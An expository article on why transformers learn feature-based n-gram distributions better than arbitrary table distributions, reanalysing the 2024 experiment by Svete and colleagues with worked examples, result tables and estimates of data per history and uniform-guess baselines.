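# Why transformers learn feature-based distributions better than arbitrary ones

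## Tables, shared features and inductive bias

A language model assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next in a sequence, given the symbols before it. The symbols can be words, letters or fragments of words. Chatbots write their answers by drawing one symbol after another from these probabilities, and nearly all of them run on the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer starts with random parameters and learns its probabilities from text. This raises the question of which kinds of probabilities it learns easily.

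Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, so researchers train transformers on samples from small artificial languages whose probabilities they set themselves. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of language. They derived the probabilities in the first kind from features shared by many contexts, and drew those in the second at random for each context separately. Small transformers learned the first kind well but did worse than simple counting on the second.

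### Histories and n-grams

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, illustrate the prediction task with a sentence that breaks off after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" and unlikely to be "refrigerator". The words so far are the history, and p(y | history) is the probability that the next symbol is y. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these probabilities for each of its words and for an end marker.

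Long histories almost never recur, even in a corpus the size of the web, so nobody can estimate p(y | history) for each of them directly. An n-gram language model avoids this problem by using only the last n−1 symbols. A trigram model (n = 3) would predict the missing word from "so beautifully" alone. The assumption that only these symbols matter is crude for English, but it can be exactly true of an invented language. The possible histories are then finite, and a researcher can list them all.

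### One distribution per history, or one formula for all

The most general n-gram model gives every history its own distribution. These distributions form a table with a row for each history and a column for each possible next symbol, where the entries of one row do not constrain any other row. This is an arbitrary, or table, distribution. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and two-word histories, the table has 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million rows. Each row holds 1,000 probabilities that must sum to one, so 999 of them are free, and the whole table has about a billion free numbers.

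The alternative is to compute the probabilities from a description of the history. Let h(history) be a vector, that is, a list of numbers that stand for features of the history, and let E be a matrix with one row for each possible next symbol. Multiplying E by h gives one score per symbol. These scores are the logits, and E is the output matrix. The function softmax turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials:

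p(y | history) = softmax(E h(history))_y

For example, if two symbols have logits 1 and 0, their exponentials are 2.72 and 1, so their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

Every history uses the same matrix E and the same rule for computing h. A distribution of this form is a shared-feature distribution; Svete and colleagues call it representation-based. The simplest rule for h gives each word a vector and joins the vectors of the words in the history end to end. With 50 numbers per word, the word vectors take 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 numbers. A two-word history then has an h of length 100, and the output matrix takes another 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 numbers, for a total of 150,000, compared with a billion for the table.

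Short, fixed-length word vectors like these are called dense features. One-hot features give each word its own coordinate, with a 1 there and 0 everywhere else, so the vectors grow with the vocabulary and no two words share a feature. A model with one-hot features still reuses parameters when the same word appears in the same position in two histories, but what it learns about "cat" never carries over to "dog". The counts for the vocabulary of 1,000 words are as follows.

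| Words in the history | Table | One-hot features | Dense features, 50 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 billion | 2 million | 150,000 |
| 3 | about 1 trillion | 3 million | 200,000 |
| 5 | about 10^18 | 5 million | 300,000 |

An arbitrary table can also be written as softmax(E h) if h is long enough. Such an h has one coordinate for each whole history, a million in the example, with a 1 for the current history and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying E by h then picks out one column of E, and if that column holds the logarithms of the probabilities in that history's row of the table, softmax returns exactly that row. A shared-feature distribution is restrictive because its h is short compared with the number of histories. The usual measure of this restriction is the rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the logits vary across histories. With an h of length 100,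 the rank cannot exceed 100, whereas the logits of an arbitrary table over 1,000 next words can vary in nearly 1,000 directions.

### What one observation does to the others

Suppose the history is a single word (cat, dog or river) and the next word is either sleeps or runs. Cat has the vector (1, 0), river has (0, 1), and dog has (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to cat than to river. The output matrix starts as all zeros, so both next words have probability 0.5 after every history.

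The learner receives a single training example, "cat sleeps". Gradient training changes each parameter a little in the direction that raises the log-probability of the observed word. With a step size of 1, the row of E for sleeps becomes (0.5, 0) and the row for runs becomes (−0.5, 0). The logits after cat are then 0.5 and −0.5, which gives sleeps a probability of 0.73. The logits after river stay the same, but those after dog become 0.4 and −0.4, which gives sleeps a probability of 0.69 even though the word dog was not in the training example.

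A learner that keeps a separate pair of logits for each history can take the same step. Its prediction after cat also rises to 0.73, but its prediction after dog stays at 0.5, no matter how many sentences about cats it trains on.

Whether the jump from 0.5 to 0.69 is a gain depends on the language, and the standard yardstick for that is the KL divergence. The log-loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the symbol that actually came. The KL divergence is the expected extra log-loss from using the learned distribution q in place of the true distribution p:

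KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over all possible y

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If dogs in the invented language sleep 80% of the time, the cat example lowers the divergence after "dog" from 0.19 to 0.03 (in natural logarithms). If they sleep 10% of the time, the same example raises it from 0.37 to 0.77. Svete and colleagues measure the divergence over whole strings, where the errors at successive symbols add up, so an average error of 0.1 per symbol becomes 4 over forty symbols.

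More training does not always repair a wrong inference of this kind. The vector for "dog" equals 0.8 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.6 times the vector for "river", so for any E, the logits after "dog" are the same mixture of the logits after "cat" and after "river". If the model predicts mostly "sleep" after both "cat" and "river", no choice of E lets it predict mostly "run" after "dog". A network that also learns its word vectors can change the vector for "dog", but this also changes every other prediction that uses that vector. When there are many more histories than coordinates, such conflicts are hard to avoid unless the language happens to have a matching structure.

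The example also makes precise the idea of "inductive bias", which is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Take an output matrix with (0.5, −0.67) in the row for sleeps and (−0.5, 0.67) in the row for runs. It gives the same 0.73 after cat and leaves dog at 0.5. The formula permits this solution, and it fits the single training example equally well. But gradient training from zeros never reaches it, because cat is the only history in the data and every step therefore adds a multiple of the vector for cat. The preference for treating dogs like cats thus comes partly from the features and partly from the starting point and the training method, so it can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

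### Counting

The traditional way to estimate a table is to count. Jurafsky and Martin use a corpus of three sentences, "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" is followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so the estimated probabilities after "I" are 2/3 for "am" and 1/3 for "do". These are the maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning that no other probabilities make the observed corpus more probable. Counting also gives every continuation missing from the corpus a probability of zero, and a single such continuation in a test text makes the log-loss infinite.

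Add-λ smoothing repairs this by adding a small number λ to every count before dividing:

p(y | history) = (count of history followed by y + λ) / (count of history + λ × number of possible next symbols)

The small corpus has ten different words, which with the end marker makes eleven possible next symbols. With λ = 1, "am" after "I" has probability (2 + 1)/(3 + 11) = 0.21, and an unseen continuation such as "green" has probability 1/14 = 0.07, which is heavy smoothing for three observations. With λ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.02. After a history that never occurred, every symbol has probability λ/(11λ) = 1/11, whatever λ is.

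Counting with add-λ therefore also has an inductive bias, towards the uniform distribution, and it shares no information between histories. Absolute discounting and Witten–Bell smoothing, two other count-based estimators that Svete and colleagues describe, mix in estimates from shorter histories, so two histories with the same last word influence each other. This helps on natural text, but when the rows of a table are drawn independently, no method can use the other rows to estimate the row for a history missing from the training data. If a transformer does worse than counting on such a table, it either makes poorer use of the histories that did occur or applies what it has learned to histories where it does not hold.

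### Learned word vectors and attention

In the toy example, somebody had already placed dog near cat, but a real model has to get its vectors from data. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, showed that a network could learn them along with its other parameters. They were responding to the number of possible word sequences. The joint distribution of ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has up to 10^50 − 1 free parameters, and almost every sentence in a test text is new. They wanted a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to assign nearly as high a probability to "A dog was running in a room", because each word in one sentence has a counterpart with a similar role in the other.

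Their network looks up a learned vector for each of the last n−1 words, concatenates the vectors, and passes them through a hidden layer, then an output matrix and softmax. This feedforward design, which has no attention, is called the neural n-gram model. Its number of parameters grows only in proportion to the vocabulary and to n. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss, so lower is better. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English, the best count-based model had a perplexity of 312, 24% higher than the 252 of the best version of the network. That version averaged the network's probabilities with those of a trigram model; the best network on its own reached 268. Averaging always helped, which suggested to Bengio and colleagues that the network's errors and the trigram model's errors occurred in different places. On a larger corpus of news text, the advantage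 shrank to about 8%.

A transformer also ends with an output matrix and softmax, but it builds h differently. It starts with a vector for each symbol of the text so far, which includes information about the symbol's position. In each layer, learned matrices turn each position's vector into three others, called a query, a key and a value. Each position's query is compared with its own key and those of all earlier positions to give scores, which softmax turns into weights that sum to one. The average of the values under those weights is added to the position's vector. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feedforward network then transforms the result, and further layers repeat the procedure. The vector at the last position after the last layer is h. Since the same matrices process every history, a training step on one history will generally change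 the predictions after many others, as it did for cat and dog.

### Representing a table and learning one

Transformers with certain kinds of attention can represent tables exactly, so an inability to represent them would not explain why these transformers do badly on them. Svete and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that for every n-gram model, there is a transformer that gives exactly the same probability to every string. One layer with n−1 heads is enough, as is one head with n−1 layers. The proofs assume hard attention, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. A variant of the proof for n−1 heads uses sparse attention, which replaces softmax in the attention heads with a function that can set weights to exactly zero.

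For a two-word history such as "the cat", the version with n−1 heads uses two heads. One puts all its weight on the last position and copies out the one-hot vector for "cat". The other does the same one position further back and copies out the one-hot vector for "the". Placed end to end, the two vectors have 2,000 coordinates, two of which are 1. A feedforward layer then has one unit for each possible history. The unit for "the cat" adds the coordinate for "the" in first place to the coordinate for "cat" in second place, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. This is a logical AND, since the unit outputs 1 only if both words are there. Exactly one of the million units is therefore on, and it selects the column of the output matrix that stores the log-probabilities for that history. The construction is the enormous one-hot h from before, with attention used to find the right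 coordinate.

The version with n−1 layers builds the same vector by having each layer copy forward what the preceding position holds, until the last position contains the entire history. Svete and Cotterell also give a version with a single head and a single layer, but it uses components that are less standard and numbers whose precision must grow with the length of the string. Because several constructions work, they warn interpretability researchers that the attention weights of individual heads are not enough to determine whether a trained transformer has learned an n-gram model.

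Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* that one type of hard-attention transformer, used as a language model, can express exactly the distributions of counter-free deterministic automata. These automata have finitely many states, and repeating the same string eventually stops changing the state, so they cannot track whether a symbol has occurred an odd or even number of times. An n-gram model is counter-free because its state is just the last n−1 symbols.

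These results concern which parameters exist. In the construction with n−1 heads, h has as many coordinates as there are histories, and for the 1,000-word vocabulary the output matrix alone has a billion entries, as many as the table it stores. In principle, h could shrink to about the size of the vocabulary, but the layers below would then have to hold the billion free numbers. Svete and Cotterell point out that trained models usually have dense vectors, unlike the one-hot vectors in the proof, and that practitioners don't use hard attention. Ordinary softmax attention never gives a symbol a weight of exactly zero, so irrelevant symbols always have a small influence. They conjecture that transformers with softmax attention can still approximate language models whose strings have a finite average length, but leave the proof for later.

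They also do not show whether training on data would find such parameters. Gradient training begins at random parameter values, where histories overlap in h. It would have to separate every pair of histories whose predictions differ, using only the samples in which each occurs. The theorem does not bound how many samples or training steps that takes.

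## The experiment with random n-gram languages

Svete and colleagues tested whether training finds such parameters. They generated random n-gram languages, trained small transformers and several simpler learners on strings from each language, and measured how far the learned probabilities were from the true ones. They presented the results at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2024.

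### Generating the languages

A table language has one row of next-symbol probabilities for each possible history. Each row was drawn independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over probability distributions, with α = 0.1. With α = 1, every possible row is equally likely. With smaller values, most of the probability in a row tends to fall on a few symbols. At α = 0.1 and 16 symbols, an average row is about as uncertain as an even choice among three symbols.

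In a one-hot language, h is the concatenation of the one-hot vectors of the last n−1 symbols, and the entries of the output matrix are drawn from a standard normal distribution. In a dense language, each symbol has a random vector of 16 numbers, and h is the concatenation of these vectors. The output matrix is the product of two random matrices. One reduces h to R numbers, and the other computes all the logits from those R numbers, so the output matrix has rank at most R. Svete and colleagues used R = 2, 8 and 16, because an earlier study of random automata had found that rank predicts how hard a language is to learn. In all three kinds of language, a string ends with the same small probability after every symbol, which gives an expected length of 40.

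The tables had to be small because the generator stores every row. They have n = 2, 4 or 6 and alphabets of 8, 12 or 16 symbols. The largest has 16^5, or about a million, full-length histories and nearly 16 million free parameters. The feature-based languages can be much bigger, with n = 4, 8 or 12 and alphabets of 64, 128 or 256 symbols. At the largest size there are about 3 × 10^26 possible histories, but only about 11,000 parameters determine all the probabilities of a dense language of rank 16. Svete and colleagues also generated small dense languages with the same n and alphabets as the tables, to compare the two directly.

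The experiment used five random languages for each setting, with 50,000 training strings and 30,000 test strings sampled from each language. No string appeared in both sets. The training strings for each language contained about 2 million symbols in total.

### The learners and the score

The transformers follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but are far smaller, with 500,000 to 4 million parameters. They have one or n attention heads, one or n layers, and either ordinary softmax attention or sparse attention. Each made ten passes over the training strings.

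Svete and colleagues compared them with three other methods:

- The count-based estimators are add-λ smoothing, absolute discounting and Witten–Bell smoothing. The results combine them under one heading and give the best score for each setting.
- The log-linear model multiplies one-hot features of the history by a learned output matrix. Its features are the ones that generate the one-hot languages.
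- The neural n-gram model learns a vector of 128 numbers for each symbol and passes the joined vectors through one hidden layer of 512 units.

These three methods need a fixed history length. Svete and colleagues trained each method with the true n, with n−2, and with a larger value (2n, or 20 when n = 12), so one version always had the correct history length. The transformers can attend to up to 256 symbols and have to learn which ones matter.

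The score is the learned model's KL divergence from the true language, taken over whole strings. Calculating it exactly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of histories, so it was estimated by averaging, over the test strings, the log-probability under the true language minus the log-probability under the learned model. The estimate can be slightly negative when the true divergence is close to zero.

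### Tables and dense features at the same size

The clearest contrast comes from the languages with n = 6, where the history is five symbols long. Lower scores are better.

| Alphabet | Language | Counting | Log-linear | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | table | 3.04 | 101.42 | 60.87 | 67.06 |
| 8 | dense | 2.36 | 21.96 | 1.50 | 4.63 |
| 12 | table | 17.34 | 109.60 | 79.77 | 77.95 |
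| 12 | dense | 2.45 | 27.10 | 1.43 | 2.80 |
| 16 | table | 50.35 | 117.83 | 90.01 | 86.38 |
| 16 | dense | 3.11 | 28.37 | 1.63 | 3.68 |

Counting beats the transformers on tables at every alphabet size. The 8-symbol table is the most informative because the usual explanations for the transformers' score of 67.06 don't apply. Each of its 32,768 full-length histories occurs about 60 times on average in the training data, which is enough for counting to score 3.04. The table has roughly 229,000 free numbers, and even the smallest transformer has more parameters than that. The rank of the logits isn't the obstacle either, since with eight symbols and an end marker the logits can vary in at most eight directions, and h has 128 coordinates in these transformers. With 16 symbols, each history occurs only about twice on average, and counting does badly too.

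Scores of 67 and 86 show that the transformers learned very little about these tables that carried over to new strings. A learner that gave all symbols the same probability, and got only the stopping rate right, would score about 55 on the 8-symbol table and 64 on the 16-symbol table in natural logarithms, or 79 and 92 in base 2. Svete and colleagues do not state which base they used. The transformers did slightly better than this learner if the scores are in base 2, and worse if they are in natural logarithms. Doing worse is possible when a model fits chance patterns in its training strings.

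The log-linear model scores worse than a uniform guess on these tables, whichever logarithm base the scores use, so beating it is little evidence that a transformer has learned a table well. The model does badly even when n = 2. The history is then a single symbol, so the model has a separate set of logits for every history and can represent any table exactly. Yet it scores 59.76 on the 16-symbol table, compared with 0.18 for counting. Something must have gone wrong in training, possibly because the learning rate was 0.1, a thousand times that of the transformers.

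Transformers can learn smaller tables. At n = 2 they match counting. At n = 4 they score 0.18, 4.68 and 10.98 on the three alphabets, while counting does better, with −1.00, 0.23 and 1.86. Transformers still do much better at n = 4 than the neural n-gram model, which scores 16.29 with 12 symbols and 40.00 with 16. The 16-symbol table at n = 4 has 4,096 full-length histories, each occurring about 490 times on average. Because the amount of training data is fixed, a larger table means fewer observations per history, so these results can't separate the effect of table size from the effect of having fewer observations.

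On the dense languages with n = 6, the transformers' scores fall to between 2.80 and 4.63, which is a large improvement. Counting still has the better average in all three cases, although with 12 symbols the gap is well within the spread between languages. Counting also improves, from 50.35 to 3.11 with 16 symbols. The scores probably improve because the random dense features make the next symbol much more predictable, so fewer different histories occur. Counting does about equally well on both kinds of language only with 8 symbols, although Svete and colleagues write that it does equally well on both. At n = 2, the transformers do worse on dense languages, where they score between 1.34 and 1.58, than on tables, where they score between −0.48 and 0.18. This contradicts their claim that every method does better on feature-based languages in every setting.

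### Where transformers overtake counting

The transformers' advantage over counting appears in the larger dense languages. These are the scores for rank 16:

| n | Alphabet | Counting | Log-linear | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2.11 | 32.05 | 1.14 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 128 | 3.40 | 37.10 | 1.98 | 5.04 |
| 4 | 256 | 5.00 | 40.61 | 2.17 | 5.63 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.72 | 40.45 | 5.96 | 9.52 |
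| 8 | 128 | 54.95 | 58.26 | 9.13 | 14.72 |
| 8 | 256 | 67.64 | 62.00 | 9.06 | 16.89 |
| 12 | 64 | 58.17 | 43.40 | 7.71 | 14.73 |
| 12 | 128 | 74.09 | 49.75 | 9.87 | 22.79 |
| 12 | 256 | 89.90 | 61.60 | 11.20 | 33.99 |

At n = 4, counting still does slightly better. At n = 8 and n = 12, the transformers' scores are about a quarter to two fifths of counting's. Most histories in a test string are new at these lengths, so counting can only fall back on shorter ones or on the uniform distribution. The transformers can use what they learned about each symbol in other histories.

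The neural n-gram model can do this too, and it beats the transformers in every row, as it does on all the small dense languages. It has no attention, so the advantage over counting doesn't require attention. Svete and colleagues write in their abstract that transformers outperform methods designed specifically for n-gram models. This is true for counting at n = 8 and above and for the log-linear model, but not for the neural n-gram model, which they rank first in their main text.

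The baselines' scores depend partly on choosing the right history length. When Svete and colleagues gave the count-based estimators a history length of 2n, the estimators' scores at n = 4 rose to 3.49, 7.30 and 10.21, worse than the largest transformers' 2.42, 5.02 and 5.51. A window that was too long barely affected the neural n-gram model, but at n = 4 a window two symbols too short raised its scores from about 1 or 2 to between 77 and 88. In practice, the right history length isn't known in advance, and a transformer can start with a long window with little disadvantage.

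Higher rank makes dense languages harder for both networks. At n = 12 with 256 symbols, the transformers' score rises from 4.34 at rank 2 to 14.30 at rank 8 and 25.15 at rank 16, and the neural n-gram model's rises from 0.31 to 7.34 and 11.20. The scores at rank 2 vary widely between languages, with a standard deviation of about 31 for the transformers. Some of these numbers are also unstable, since the main results give 33.99 instead of 25.15 for the same setting. The log-linear model's scores hardly change with rank. Counting shows no consistent rise either, and with 64 symbols it does best at rank 16.

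### One-hot features

One-hot languages lie between the two extremes, since they share parameters across histories but not across symbols.

| n | Alphabet | Counting | Log-linear | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 16.78 | 40.36 | −1.14 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 128 | 28.67 | 42.44 | 0.84 | 6.90 |
| 4 | 256 | 47.18 | 56.95 | 17.82 | 35.03 |
| 8 | 64 | 76.08 | 36.33 | 5.27 | 10.36 |
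| 8 | 128 | 94.45 | 40.95 | 13.08 | 40.33 |
| 8 | 256 | 112.85 | 53.01 | 35.84 | 98.79 |
| 12 | 64 | 104.57 | 32.43 | 7.61 | 14.38 |
| 12 | 128 | 130.03 | 40.01 | 22.48 | 70.50 |
| 12 | 256 | 141.89 | 51.14 | 45.11 | 118.36 |

With 64 symbols, the transformers do about as well as on dense languages, and at n = 4 they do slightly better. This contradicts Svete and colleagues' statement that transformers do better on dense languages in all settings. The gap between the two kinds of language grows with the alphabet. With 256 symbols and n = 12, the transformers score 118.36, which is more than three times their score on the dense language of that size and far worse than the log-linear model's 51.14, even though the log-linear model does badly elsewhere. Svete and colleagues attribute its relative success here to the match between its features and the language.

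The size of h may also contribute. The transformers' h has 128 coordinates, so their logits have rank at most 128. As the generator is described, a one-hot output matrix could have a rank as high as 256 in the largest alphabet. But the heading of the results gives the rank as 16. If that is correct, this explanation fails, because 16 is well below the transformers' limit.

Even so, the transformers beat counting in all nine one-hot settings, including the three where they do clearly worse than the log-linear model. Sharing parameters across histories is evidently enough to beat counting, even when the symbols have nothing in common. The neural n-gram model is again the best in every row, although it represents each of the 256 symbols with only 128 numbers.

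### What predicts a transformer's score

To summarise all the transformer runs, Svete and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts the divergence as a weighted sum of properties of the language and the transformer. A positive coefficient means divergence rises with the property, so the language is harder to learn.

| Property | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| dense features (rather than one-hot) | −1.28 |
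| n | 0.63 |
| number of layers | −0.33 |
| alphabet size | 0.28 |
| rank | 0.17 |
| number of heads | −0.15 |
| sparse attention | −0.06 |
| entropy of the language | −0.05 |

The regression accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.665). Svete and colleagues conclude from the size of the coefficients that dense features matter most, followed by n.

The coefficient of −1.28 most likely compares dense with one-hot features, not tables with shared features, because the regression includes rank, which is set only for feature-based languages. The intercept of 0.99 supports this reading. There are three dense ranks for each one-hot language, so about three quarters of the runs should be on dense languages. About half should use sparse attention. The average prediction is then 0.99 − 0.75 × 1.28 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0, as expected if the divergence is in standard deviations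 from its mean and the yes-or-no properties are coded as 0 and 1.

If so, a dense language scores 1.28 standard deviations lower than a one-hot language with the same n, alphabet and other properties. But the coefficient for n is the effect of a change of one standard deviation, while going from one-hot to dense is a change of about 2.3 standard deviations. On the same scale, dense features would have a coefficient of about −0.55, slightly weaker than that of n, so the ranking of the top two depends partly on the units used.

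The coefficients for heads and layers agree with Svete and Cotterell's constructions, in which a transformer uses n−1 heads or n−1 layers to read a history. On dense languages with 64 symbols, transformers with one head and one layer score 3.17 at n = 4, close to the best transformers' 2.43, but 50.79 at n = 12, where the best score 14.73.

Sparse attention has a statistically significant but tiny coefficient. The gain is larger in a direct comparison on dense languages. With 64 symbols, sparse attention lowers the score from 2.58 to 2.43 at n = 4, from 14.47 to 9.52 at n = 8 and from 23.74 to 14.73 at n = 12. All the transformer scores in the dense table for larger alphabets come from models with sparse attention. In the hardest setting, softmax transformers, the kind people use in practice, score 47.79, compared with 33.99 for sparse attention. They still clearly beat counting at n = 8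 and n = 12. Svete and colleagues suggest that small weights on irrelevant symbols may add up to errors that sparse attention avoids, and they call for further study.

*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a reason to treat regressions like this one with care. It examines the practice of sampling many random languages, training a model on each and correlating the model's score with some property of the data. It uses probabilistic finite automata, machines that emit symbols while moving at random between a fixed number of states. In one example, an automaton produces either strings of a's or strings with an odd number of b's. Making the odd-b strings rarer also changes the average string length. If a model then does badly on them, the cause could be the lack of examples,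 the change in length or the inherent difficulty of the task.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues devised a sampling method that fixes how often a chosen event occurs in the training data, without favouring automata in which it is naturally common. For a large set of random automata with dozens of states, the correlation between the number of examples and performance had the opposite sign from the causal effect.

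This problem affects the n-gram experiment less, because Svete and colleagues set n, the alphabet, the rank and the type of features themselves. But changing one setting can still change several things at once. For example, dense features can also make a language more predictable. The problem is most likely to affect the entropy coefficient, because entropy is an outcome of the random draws. The entropy effect is also barely significant (p = 0.034).

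### Conclusions and follow-ups

Svete and colleagues conclude that transformers have a good inductive bias towards shared-feature n-gram models, and they stress that parameter sharing in the true language is important for a transformer to learn it well. On tables, they write, transformers "struggle to approximate even simple probability distributions whose next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary". The results for n = 6 strongly support this, but those for n = 2 and n = 4 show that transformers have little trouble with a small enough table.

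The experiment has two acknowledged limitations. The theorems behind it assume hard attention, or sparse attention with position information that can grow without bound, and neither is practical for training. The experiment therefore used softmax or sparse attention with bounded position information, so it does not test the constructions themselves. It also used n-gram languages to stay close to the theory, but these are very simple, which makes it harder to generalise the results to more complex languages.

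Later work has moved on to other questions instead of repeating the comparison. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) study n-gram models that a transformer must infer from its input sequence. In the 2026 experiments, trained transformers beat add-α counting (another name for add-λ).

*Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure more directly relevant to the tables. The m-local entropy of a language is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m−1 symbols before it. To vary it, Someya and colleagues reversed or shuffled the words in each sentence of an English corpus in ways that can be undone exactly. Such a shuffle leaves the overall entropy of the language unchanged, but it can move informative words further from the words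 they help predict. Transformers did worse as local entropy rose, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one symbol at a time. The same pattern appeared in languages from random automata.

By this measure, large tables should be hard to learn for reasons beyond the lack of shared features. In a table language with n = 6 and 16 symbols, knowing only the last four symbols leaves 16 possible histories, whose rows are unrelated. If these histories are about equally common, the average of their rows is close to uniform, so knowing the four symbols barely helps predict the next one. In a dense language, the same four symbols supply four fifths of the terms in every logit. A network that first learns to predict from nearby symbols would therefore make early progress on the dense language and almost none on the table language.

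## What the n-gram experiment does and does not isolate

The transformers did badly on large tables and well on shared features, which suggests that the architecture is better suited to shared features. But the two kinds of language may also differ in how much data there is for each history, how much training they need and how predictable they are. The appendices to Svete and colleagues' paper describe the settings in enough detail to estimate these differences. The occurrences per history, numbers of updates, uniform-guessing scores and logit sizes given here are calculated from those settings. Svete and colleagues do not report them.

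### Data per history

At n = 6, each full history occurs in the 2 million training symbols about 61 times on average when there are 8 distinct symbols, about 8 times when there are 12, and about twice when there are 16.

Counting is an unusually strong baseline on these tables. If a learner knows that each row comes from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α, its best estimate of a symbol's probability is (count + α) divided by (total count + α × number of symbols), which is add-λ smoothing with λ = α. Svete and colleagues drew the rows with α = 0.1 and tried λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Their estimator with λ = 0.1 was therefore almost exactly the ideal learner for these tables, apart from its treatment of the end marker. No other method, whatever its architecture, could beat it by much on average.

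Doing worse than counting on a table is therefore not in itself evidence of a preference, and the size of the gap matters. With 16 symbols, even counting, a nearly ideal learner, scores 50.35, so much of the transformers' 86.38 comes from a lack of data. But a lack of data can't explain their failure on the 8-symbol table, where counting scores 3.04.

The smaller tables show how the transformers got there:

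| Table | Histories | Occurrences of each | Counting | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 4, 8 symbols | 512 | 3,900 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| n = 4, 12 symbols | 1,728 | 1,160 | 0.23 | 16.29 | 4.68 |
| n = 4, 16 symbols | 4,096 | 490 | 1.86 | 40.00 | 10.98 |
| n = 6, 8 symbols | 32,768 | 61 | 3.04 | 60.87 | 67.06 |

The transformers practically match counting on the smallest table, since the estimates can be off by about a point. That table's rows are as arbitrary as the largest table's, so the transformers can evidently learn arbitrary rows, but they need many more occurrences of each history than counting does.

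If failure on tables indicates a preference for shared features, that preference looks weaker in transformers than in the neural n-gram model, which does much worse on the tables with 12 and 16 symbols at n = 4. However, the neural n-gram model was trained with dropout, which switched off each hidden unit with probability 0.5 at each training step. Dropout discourages a network from memorising individual cases, which it must do to learn a table.

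### Comparison with a uniform guess

A uniform guess has an expected extra loss per symbol of log K minus the average entropy of a row, where K is the size of the alphabet. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions*, give a formula for the expected entropy under a Dirichlet distribution after some observations. With no observations, it reduces to

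E[H] = ψ(Kα + 1) − ψ(α + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For K = 8 and α = 0.1, this is ψ(1.8) − ψ(1.1) = 0.285 + 0.424 = 0.71 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Since log 8 = 2.08, a uniform guess loses 1.37 nats per symbol, or 55 nats over forty symbols. Dividing by log 2 gives 79 bits. The calculation assumes that the guesser knows the stopping rate and that common histories have typical rows.

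| Alphabet (n = 6) | Average entropy of a row, nats | Uniform guess, nats | Uniform guess, bits | Neural n-gram | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 55 | 79 | 60.87 | 67.06 |
| 12 | 0.97 | 61 | 88 | 79.77 | 77.95 |
| 16 | 1.17 | 64 | 92 | 90.01 | 86.38 |

Svete and colleagues probably used base-2 logarithms, which would put their scores in bits rather than nats. They trained the neural n-gram model with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving, so the model should not end up much worse than a uniform guess. Its scores are far above the uniform guess's score if they are in nats, but below it in all three cases if they are in bits.

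If so, the transformers removed 12 of the 79 bits on the 8-symbol table, about 15%. Part of this gain is easy to achieve. The generator pads the start of each string with a beginning marker, so the first symbol has one possible history, the second has eight and the third has 64. Each of these histories occurs hundreds of times or more. Learning only the rows for these histories would save about 6 bits.

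That leaves about 6 bits for the rest of the string. A model that used only the last four symbols could do better. Eight rows share each four-symbol ending, and their average still differs from the uniform distribution by about 0.2 nats. Over a whole string, this adds up to roughly 12 bits, or more if some of the eight histories are much more common than others. The transformers had therefore probably not learned even how the next symbol depends on the last four, or they had learned it and then lost it by overfitting.

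### Length of training

The transformers trained for ten passes over the data in batches of 128. Svete and colleagues do not say whether each string formed its own training sequence, which would give about 3,900 updates, or whether the code packed strings end to end into sequences of 256 symbols, the context length, which would give only about 600. Either way, the training run was short. With separate strings, a batch contains about 5,100 symbols, so a given history in the 8-symbol table appears about once every six batches.

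AdamW, the training algorithm, usually changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate, here 0.0001, in one update. A parameter could therefore move by about 0.4 in 3,900 updates, but by only 0.06 in 600. The transformers still learned tables with a few thousand rows under these limits, but the limits may have mattered for tables with 32,768 rows.

The neural n-gram model's failure does not rule out short training as the explanation for the transformers' failure. The n-gram model made up to twenty passes over the data, in batches of 128. If these were batches of single histories rather than strings, it could have made about 250,000 updates, far more than the transformers. But its learning rate was half theirs and it used heavy dropout, so its failure doesn't show what a transformer would do after that many updates.

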